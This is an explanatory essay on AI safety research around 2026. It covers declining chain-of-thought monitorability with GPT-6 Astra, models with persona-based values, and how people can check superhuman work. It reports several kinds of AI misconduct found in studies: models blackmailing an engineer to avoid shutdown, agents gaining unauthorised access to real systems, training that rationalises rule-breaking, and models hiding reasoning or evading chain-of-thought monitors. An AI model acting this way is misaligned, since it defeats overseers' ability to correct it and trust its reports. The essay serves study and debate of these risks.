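### Better prediction means more thinking per token

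A November 2026 OpenAI study found that RL and model-generated text can give models more control over their reasoning. It also measured no-CoT capability, which is how difficult a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. This capability rose with some changes to the model's design and as models got better at predicting text.

The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at each of $N$ places in a text, then

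$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Models with lower perplexity probably do more silent reasoning, because a model has no scratchpad during pretraining. Suppose a textbook contains the sentence "The train leaves at 14:35, takes 2 hours 50 minutes and arrives at 17:25." Unless the model has memorised the sentence, it has to do the sum inside its layers to predict the arrival time. Writers often work something out and record only the result, and a model gets better at predicting these results by doing more reasoning in each pass through its layers.

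draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the link is consistent, and urges all the leading companies to publish how perplexity and no-CoT capability are related in their own models, as OpenAI has. This is some of the best evidence for a real conflict between competence and legibility. Better prediction is one of the most basic ways to make a model more capable, and it seems to make the model less dependent on writing even if nobody wants that.

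But models can also improve in other ways. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about 52% as fast as the best downloadable reasoning models' scores did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. OpenAI has suggested capping perplexity to slow AI development, but Ivanov's estimate implies that a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. If the remaining progress came mainly from longer written reasoning, that could help keep reasoning legible, because models could become more capable and still need to reason in writing. But Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading companies' models, and a cap wouldn't stop RL from giving models more control over what they write.

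### How much a model can do without writing

The largest jump so far came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Astra, without any written reasoning, solved mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models solved problems that take such a student about 6 minutes.

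Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explain one way to estimate such times. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, questions from 43 sets of tests and made them answer without reasoning first. They also estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times came from existing data or small trials with people, and a language model guessed the rest. For each model, they then fitted a curve to its chance of success on a question that takes a person $t$ minutes:

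$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $b$ sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the question length at which the model succeeds half the time. With $h=3$ minutes and $b=1$, a model would solve 75% of one-minute questions, 50% of three-minute ones and 20% of twelve-minute ones.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. If that continued, models would reach about 25 minutes in 2030. Ward and colleagues used a much broader set of questions than the Institute, so Astra's 40 minutes isn't directly comparable with their trend. Still, going from 6 minutes to 40 is nearly three doublings, which would take nearly three years at the pace they found.

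Part of the jump may be due to contamination, which means that the test problems, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, so the model could remember answers instead of working them out. The Institute warned in September that this might have inflated its estimate for Astra, which was then 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. But contamination would have to have inflated the estimate a great deal for Astra to fit the old trend. Even if it had doubled the later estimate of 40 minutes, the true figure would be 20 minutes, more than three times the figure for earlier models.

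A student may need the 40 minutes because she tries three methods that fail and then checks her arithmetic twice. A model that finds the right method immediately might need only a short chain of steps. Solving such a problem therefore doesn't show that a model could plan something that requires 40 minutes of steady, step-by-step thinking without writing out its reasoning.

In other ways, tests like these may underestimate what a model can do. Answering at once is unnatural for a model that has learned to reason first, and a model could do better by hiding some of its reasoning in innocent-looking text. It could also write down only the harmless parts of a harmful task. An accountant stealing from her firm can do most of the arithmetic openly, because it looks like ordinary bookkeeping, and keep only its purpose in her head.

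Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to work out whether it is being tested, but probably not to plan a long campaign for power. They expect 25 minutes to allow much more. They also stress that they measured only what models could do silently. In practice, some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

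Writing still helps models a great deal. Ward and colleagues compare their result with METR's earlier work on software tasks, in which models could reason in writing and the time horizon doubled about every six months. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that until GPT-5.5, the gap between what models could do with and without writing was roughly doubling every year. Although models could do more without writing, they depended on it more than ever for their best work. They would therefore still have to write out their most ambitious plans, where an overseer could read them, but could form a growing number of smaller plans without writing.

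### Adding depth without adding words

Developers can also give a model more steps by changing its design. With recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, a model runs the same text through some or all of its layers several times before it writes the next token. A more radical design would drop the words and feed the model's internal state back to its first layer, so that it could reason for as long as it liked without writing. Researchers often call this "neuralese". For a model with 100 layers, the designs compare like this:

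| Design | Longest chain of steps between tokens | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 | Every result that goes back to the first layer |
| All layers run twice | 200 | Results from every second pass |
| Internal state fed back | No fixed limit | Only what the model chooses to write |

Neuralese is tempting because words carry so little information. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas a model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Converting a model's thoughts into tokens loses most of that detail, but it also makes the thoughts readable.

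In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth. The technique alarmed some AI safety researchers (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He had relied heavily on written reasoning when he helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He mainly feared that companies would keep adding silent steps until models hardly needed words. Another researcher, Alex Mallen, expected such models to develop concepts that people don't understand, which might make even a perfect record of their internal activity hard to interpret.

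Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. This relieved some of the critics. If he is right, Astra is much closer to the second row of the table than to the third.

A model with twice the depth could still do much more than twice as much reasoning without writing it down. In the parcel game, six rounds of doubling cover about 64 passes, and twelve cover about 4,000. Few real problems allow such an efficient shortcut.

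### Why Astra became harder to monitor

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, accepts that OpenAI can rely on its models' written reasoning less and less. He gives three reasons:

1. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise private reasoning, but it has to supervise many of these other activities, and the boundary has become blurred.
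2. Models have become better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

The third reason fits both the work on perplexity and the Institute's measurement. There is also direct evidence for the second reason. OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, and in chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In some tests, Astra also evaded monitors that had access only to its chain of thought, though monitors that also had access to its actions remained reliable.

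Pachocki's reasons do not include a change in the network's design. Korbak, who was then at OpenAI, likewise attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to recurrent depth or direct pressure on the chain of thought. He had found that control over reasoning and capability without a chain of thought rose together across several generations of models.

*Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that capability explains all of the decline in monitorability. The decline was larger than earlier models suggested it would be, and apparently nobody predicted it. In OpenAI's tests in March, RL had reduced models' control over their reasoning, but it increased Astra's, so something about the training must have changed. Recurrent depth must also have had some effect, even if OpenAI is right that it was small. Monitoring still worked almost as well as before on several tests, and most of the decline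 came from tests where a model might have a reason not to show its thinking, such as those involving destructive actions. If Astra simply needed to write less, it would probably have become harder to monitor on all the tests.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) offers a more innocent explanation for why Astra writes less. Better models make fewer mistakes and go back over their work less often, so they don't need to write as much. One of Sol's sister models uses 80% more tokens than Sol to do about as well, and nobody takes this as evidence that Sol's reasoning is hidden. This is a good point about length, but it doesn't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes. It is also only partly reassuring, because a shorter text gives an overseer less to check even if no reasoning is hidden.

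Capability and design probably both contributed, since OpenAI's November study found that either can raise no-CoT capability. The study doesn't show how much each contributed to Astra's. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a version that predicts text equally well but doesn't reuse its layers.

The answer matters because developers can reverse a design choice, but reversing a decline caused by competence itself would mean giving up some competence. *Astra is hard to monitor* therefore calls OpenAI's explanation the worst case and expresses hope that it is wrong. OpenAI expects the decline to continue as models improve. Researchers at the AI Security Institute also expected some decline, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the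 researchers anticipated.

### Keeping models dependent on writing

Developers still have some choice about how fast this happens. They can limit silent depth, accept the monitorability tax, or train models to write more informative reasoning, as Anwar and colleagues did. But a model with something to hide could stop writing informative reasoning, since it is only a habit. Pachocki also wants to train monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity, which would help even if the model wrote nothing.

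If silent reasoning turns out to be cheaper or better, a company that avoids it will fall behind competitors that use it, and Mallen thinks a company would find it very costly to switch back. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies develop and publish standard tests of monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki himself co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice has developers file such reports with its AI Office.

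Reporting would let outsiders see how fast models' need to reason in writing is declining, but it doesn't set a minimum level of legibility. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline in legibility "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't said what the limit is, so competitors can't tell how much legibility they would have to preserve to match it.

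## Do values learned from human text survive training for hard goals?

As models' reasoning becomes harder to read, people have to rely more on the models having good values. Today's chatbots seem to have picked up a fair amount of ordinary decency, at least partly from human writing. Developers then train them to achieve difficult goals, and researchers disagree about whether that decency will survive this training.

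### How a model gets a character

To predict human text well, a model has to keep track of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. If David then writes her a lukewarm reference, the model also needs some concept of honesty and harm to make sense of it as a small betrayal. Pretraining contains a vast number of such stories, along with apologies, arguments and court reports. A model that learns to predict them learns what people call lying and how liars tend to excuse themselves.

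A language model trained on human text learns to play dishonest characters as well as honest ones. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call each of these characters a persona. When you use a chatbot, the model is in effect continuing a script in which a character called the Assistant replies to a user. According to their theory, the persona selection model, later training mostly selects the Assistant's persona from those the model can already play, and then refines it.

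To predict what a training example will do, the theory asks what sort of character would respond that way. In its strictest form, training works like weighing evidence. If $P(c)$ is the weight the model gives to character $c$ before training, then after training on response $y$ to prompt $x$ the weight becomes

$$P(c\,|\,x,y) \propto P(c)\,P(y\,|\,x,c)$$

Suppose a model gives 99% of the weight to a careful programmer and 1% to a malicious one. The careful programmer leaves a serious security hole in 1% of programs, and the malicious one in 50%.

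| Training examples | Weight on the malicious programmer |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One program with a hole | 34% |
| Two programs with holes | 96% |
| Two programs with holes that the user asked for | 1% |

The last row assumes that both programmers would be equally likely to do as the user asked, so the examples provide no evidence about which one is writing. Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong, because models also learn some new things after pretraining. But it helps explain several otherwise puzzling experimental results.

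### How bad code can change a whole character

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then began to write that it wanted to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples mentioned neither. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names also wrote that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Training on the old names seems to have shifted the model towards writing like someone from the nineteenth century.

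As in the table, the effect depends on what the model was asked to do. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it explicitly, the model did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches her to be a bully, and praising her for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches her to act.

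Researchers also found a pattern of activity, which they called a "toxic persona", inside versions of GPT-4o that had turned malicious after narrow training. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the narrow training seems to have strengthened a persona the model had already learned. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would mostly find the ones from pretraining.

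It is less clear that the Assistant's character explains everything the system does. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a coin toss decides whether the user asks for a harmless sum about dice or for help poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning task 1% of the time. Before chatbot training, the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many versions of this test.

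The Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing that text. Its traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own, separate from the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues don't know which. If the model does have its own preferences, knowing the Assistant's character thoroughly would not be enough to predict what the system will do.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

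In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause and describes an attempt to fix it.

They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, but in the test the model acted on its own, with access to tools such as email. Without relevant training, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. Consistent with this explanation, it misbehaved more often in a test where the AI had a name other than Claude.

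Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on cases like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI declined to do so. They then measured the model's average rate of misbehavior across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

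| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | About 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More refusals of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the conversations in the last row, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model advises him. The model itself faces no temptation and takes no action, so it is surprising that these conversations worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better.

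The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, where training on cases like the test helped much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues think that direct training tends to remove the tested behaviour without removing its cause. The persona theory may explain why. Principled people refuse to blackmail an engineer, but so do timid people and people who suspect a trap, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that the Assistant is principled. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong is stronger evidence.

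The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not written to target blackmail. Such documents can change what a model learns later. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical training in good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

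These effects are large, but part of the improvement could come from models getting better at spotting an artificial dilemma. They could not have remembered this one, because their pretraining ended before Anthropic published it. The models trained on documents also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hasn't fully identified with the character.

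### Why good examples often don't spread

Seven months later, in December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on interpretability at Anthropic and helped write *The Persona Selection Model*, so he is not a hostile critic.

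It is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since their first attempt failed in this way and they had to try many kinds of data to find what worked. But it means their best result is a poor guide to what a typical attempt achieves.

The example of the two programmers suggests why a little bad code can corrupt a model's whole character when a lot of good behaviour often fails to improve it. A security hole is 50 times as likely to come from the malicious programmer. A secure program is only about twice as likely to come from the careful one, because the malicious one behaves normally much of the time, so it would take six secure programs to cancel out one insecure one. If this is right, ordinary good behaviour is weak training material, and developers should look for situations where only a good character would behave well.

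Training can reduce some failures in ways that generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise remedies for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best remedies also worked on a test the systems had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten problems had standard public tests, though, and developers can't target problems that nobody has noticed yet.

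### Two routes to good values

Pachocki distinguishes between an AI trying to accomplish the goal someone sets it and an AI holding principles that still guide it when the goal is unclear or the situation is strange. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki describes two ways developers currently try to produce such principles, and finds a weakness in each.

One approach is to reward good behaviour during RL, usually by having another AI judge the model's actions against a written specification or constitution. This works well on average, but it relies on the training having covered the right kinds of situation, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of bad behaviour without avoiding similar ones. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, they followed a rule against manipulating people but still did other things that plainly went against the spirit of their training.

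The other route uses what the model learned in pretraining, either by training it on carefully made documents or by steering it towards a good persona. Much of the work in *Teaching Claude Why* takes this route. Pachocki objects that the results may not survive further training. If developers train a model with generally good thoughts hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to redirect those thoughts towards whatever achieves the goal.

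Training can teach a model to rationalize breaking rules even if nobody rewards dishonesty. Suppose a model can complete a task only by breaking a rule. At first, in 95% of its attempts, it reasons that the rule applies and gives up. In the other 5%, it reasons that the rule was surely never meant for a case like this, and it succeeds. Only the successful attempts earn a reward. If each round of training doubles their odds, they make up 63% of attempts after five rounds and 98% after ten. The model would still mention the rule every time, and a reader might find its reasoning conscientious. Similarly, a salesman who is one sale short of his bonus can come to sincerely believe that the customer needs the extended warranty.

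Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. He doesn't name the model, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published six days earlier, lists "motivated reasoning" among the causes of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Another cause it lists is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

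The incidents are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in four of them, Claude's instructions falsely stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Some of what looks like motivated reasoning could therefore have been an honest mistake, although motivated reasoning also tends to protect convenient false beliefs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, most of which showed no sign of internet access, and found no other case as serious. The behaviour therefore seems to be rare, at least in the form that such a search would detect.

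### Does imitation supply the decency and RL the skill?

Sceptics generalise Pachocki's worry. They argue that a chatbot behaves decently because it learned to imitate people, many of whom were behaving decently. But imitation can't take it far beyond the best of them, so superhuman competence will have to come from RL, which rewards results regardless of how the system treats people along the way. As more of a system's ability comes from RL, less of its behaviour will come from imitation, and its decency will fade.

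AlphaGo Zero, the extreme case, has no human values at all. This does no harm because the program can only place stones on a board. A general agent trained only with RL would have no more concern for people than AlphaGo Zero has for its opponent. On this view, any mind that is good at achieving things is ruthless by default, and somebody has to build kindness in. The argument helps explain why some researchers would keep AI close to human behaviour even if it performed worse as a result.

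Marks and colleagues doubt that training teaches a language model to pursue goals in a wholly inhuman way, though they accept that a network with no pretraining can learn to do so. They argue that training tends to reuse what a model already has, much as evolution made wings and flippers from the same set of forelimb bones. A model that can already play a patient and honest engineer has a ready-made way to pursue engineering goals, so the easiest change may be to make that engineer more skilled.

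They also report that the persona theory did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded the training that follows pretraining, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. They think the theory could become much less useful as this training grows, especially if developers start training models on work unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories at once from raw sensor data.

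The sceptics' argument doesn't show that a model loses decency as it gains skill. A kind mathematician can get better at proving hard theorems without becoming less kind. The persona theory predicts that RL will damage a model's character when it rewards things a decent person wouldn't do, such as faking a test result. It gives no reason to expect damage from RL on honest work. But developers often can't tell which of the two they are rewarding, and this gets more difficult as tasks get harder.

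Another reply is that developers can reward decency along with results. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of RL. One trained only on the usual tasks. For the other, the researchers replaced 5% of these tasks with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Across 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, the second model did better on 44 and significantly worse on three, and it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average.

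In the most striking version, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating at programming and deceptive reasoning. The researchers had chosen realistic cases with competing values or uncertain facts, where blanket refusal wouldn't count as good behaviour. That may be why the effect spread, if good behaviour in hard cases is better evidence of character. The researchers later tried to corrupt the models by training them to give bad medical answers. The model with the 5% held up better, but they haven't isolated the reason.

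This is the best evidence against the idea that RL must wear human values away. It shows that a small amount of the right training improves a model in the middle of a lot of ordinary RL, but not what would happen with a hundred times as much RL on far harder goals. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents also lasted through RL, but their RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. They say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it.

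Sceptics also argue that a model's good habits might survive while its understanding of them changes. This resembles Gillen's worry about an AI that examines its own habits and finds that it doesn't endorse them all. Pretraining built machinery for predicting text, they say, and a much smarter system might conclude that it never cared about people, only about playing a consistent part. Defenders of the persona theory answer that there is no hidden self to discover, and that for a model, valuing honesty means having machinery that reliably produces honest behaviour for honest reasons. They also ask why such a change should wait for superintelligence, when today's models can already follow the argument. Neither side has much evidence, and it is hard to see how anyone could get it from present models.

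### What would settle the dispute

The two sides make different predictions about an experiment that a large company could run. The company would train several copies of one well-behaved chatbot with RL on hard tasks, for longer and longer, without any further training in good behaviour. Some copies would get only tasks on which cheating is impossible, such as formal proofs, and the others would get tasks on which cheating is sometimes rewarded. The company would then test all the copies in unfamiliar situations unrelated to the training.

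| | Only honest success earns reward | Cheating sometimes earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| If the persona theory is right | Character stays about the same | Character gets worse across the board |
| If the sceptics are right | Character gets steadily worse | Character gets worse, probably faster |

The first column is more informative, because both sides expect trouble in the second. None of the experiments described so far did this. A company that did would have to make sure the models couldn't recognise the final tests.

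Interpretability could also help answer this question. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which less than 1% of the patterns researchers found in a chatbot were new since pretraining. If that share rose sharply as developers added RL, and the new patterns determined what the model did when honesty and success conflicted, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. If the old patterns for honesty and deception still determined those choices, the case against the sceptics would be much stronger.

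### Human values in a mind with superhuman power

Even if human values survive, they may not be good enough. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considers most current models pretty well aligned. Asked to choose between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection and those a median person would reach, he would find it a close call and probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future systems.

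A median person's values are a low standard for something with power over everyone. Most of us behave well partly because we need other people and because they can stop us if we don't. Rulers whom nobody could stop have often behaved badly, and people often treat animals in their power badly too. Hardly anyone wants a species of frog to die out, but it can happen because people want the land it lives on. A system that cared for people only as much as we care for frogs could do us great harm without any malice.

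One counterargument is that past rulers feared being overthrown, and generosity could get them deposed or killed. A system with no rivals and enormous resources could give everybody a good life with almost no sacrifice, so even slight goodwill might be enough. This is a fair point about cruelty that comes from fear or scarcity, but it is less reassuring if the system has at least one preference it can never fully satisfy, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

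A flaw in a model is worse when many copies of the model are in use, because every copy has it. When one official in a hundred is corrupt, the other 99 can expose him, but if a million copies of one flawed model run a country's offices, there is no unflawed copy among them to expose the problem.

Some human values, such as people's unwillingness to be killed or brainwashed, would be dangerous in an AI even uncorrupted. The models that resorted to blackmail often reasoned that being shut down would end their important purpose, as many people would in their place. Marks and colleagues expect the dangers of a persona-based AI to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. They therefore want to add training text about characters that are rare in human writing, such as an AI that is at ease with being switched off or modified.

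Even researchers who rely on human personas want an AI that is less attached to its own survival than we are. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, asks mainly for motives that prevent an AI from going rogue when it could succeed. By that standard, an AI that cared little about its own survival would be safer than one that cared about it as we do.

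## Can people understand or check what they could not have produced?

People can judge a system's work even if they aren't sure of its values and couldn't have done the work themselves. They might learn the idea behind the work, or they might only check the result. For example, trying a key in a lock shows you whether it works, but doesn't teach you how to cut one.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

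AlphaZero applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and became superhuman without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

They started from AlphaZero's choices. In any position, its search explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity. Let $z_t^+$ be that activity at step $t$ of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^-$ the activity at the same step of a rejected one. They searched for the simplest $v$ for which

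$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{at every step } t$$

The product $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present. If the concept were "room for my pieces", the preferred continuation would have at least as much room as the rejected one at every step. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to a single position. The researchers narrowed them down in several ways:

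1. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. They tested whether each concept was teachable. An earlier version of the network, which rarely chose AlphaZero's move in positions that illustrated the concept, trained on some of those positions and then faced others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
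3. They tested whether each concept was new. They tried to rebuild it from the network's activity on 17,184 positions from human games, then from its activity on as many positions from AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

Fewer than 20 per 1,000 candidates would remain after the last two steps. The novelty test is indirect, because a pattern can be missing from a sample of human games even if some player has thought of it.

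The grandmasters, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Converted from percentages into puzzles, these were their scores:

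| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated it to that same square. The advanced pawn left a weakness near the enemy king. In one line AlphaZero considered, that weakness made a queen sacrifice worthwhile four moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

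Another concept involved giving up material to gain space. One player found AlphaZero's move in such a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar puzzle afterwards. Grandmasters also often mentioned the right move in their comments and then chose a different one, perhaps because they found it hard to go against old habits.

All four grandmasters improved, but the sample is tiny, and the fourth gained only a single puzzle. The researchers compared their student network with one trained on random positions, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters. The scores could therefore have risen without anyone learning a concept, either because the later puzzles were easier or because the players had learned that the natural move was usually wrong.

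The study is still good evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows. Many of the ideas were familiar ones combined in new ways or given a different priority, which fits the view that a strange move needn't come from an alien concept. But the researchers had selected concepts for being teachable, and four of the best players alive still missed more than half of the final puzzles. An overseer who had to learn a system's ideas before approving its decisions would approve very few decisions.

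### How professional Go changed

Professional Go provides many more games to study, though they weren't played as part of an experiment. Since AlphaGo's victory in 2016, professionals have trained with programs stronger than any person. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work linking AI in board games to better and more original human moves, but also to players converging on fewer patterns. Professionals' openings changed fastest soon after AlphaGo and then settled down.

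Their own study measures "strategic tension", which is how much the fate of one part of the board depends on what happens elsewhere, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. For each position, the researchers add a stone at a random empty point and use KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how this changes each group's prospects. After many trials, they draw a network of the groups and the areas that neither player controls yet, with strong links between groups whose prospects tend to change together. The tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, which is higher when one move can affect several fights at once than when players can treat each fight separately.

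Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its old level. Since 2016, the tension in professionals' positions has been closer to that in programs' games than it was in earlier professionals' positions.

The early start makes it harder to give AI all the credit, because programs had improved a lot by 2008 but were still far weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues argue that players didn't just get better in the ordinary way, because tension falls from beginners to experts. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a change in fashion that began before AlphaGo. The peak just after AlphaGo's victory suggests that programs at least sped up the change.

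Go players who learn to play more like a program still don't handle the resulting positions as well as it does. In evenly balanced positions, professionals make more errors as the number of fights grows, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. A player can copy a program's opening, reach a position that the program rates highly, and then not know how to continue. Go players also have unusually good conditions for learning because they can use a program to check any move in seconds, whereas a health minister can't test a policy so quickly or so often.

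### A counterexample that anyone can check

Checking a result can be much quicker than learning how to find one. The clearest case from 2026 concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. The conjecture is about rules that, for example, turn three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the rule sends nearby points to different places, so you can recover the original numbers from the result if you already have a rough idea of what they were. The conjecture was that you could then always recover them, even without that rough idea.

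In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that this was false. He had found a counterexample using the company's model Fable, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026), which takes its title from his announcement. This is the rule:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\[2pt] y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\[2pt] 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

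Its determinant is $-2$ everywhere, yet three different points go to the same place:

$$F\left(0,0,-\tfrac14\right)=F\left(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right)=F\left(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}\right)=\left(-\tfrac14,0,0\right)$$

You can check the points by hand. At the middle one, $1+xy$ is $-\tfrac12$, so the first entry is $-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$. The determinant takes longer but needs only routine algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle, in work dated the day of the announcement.

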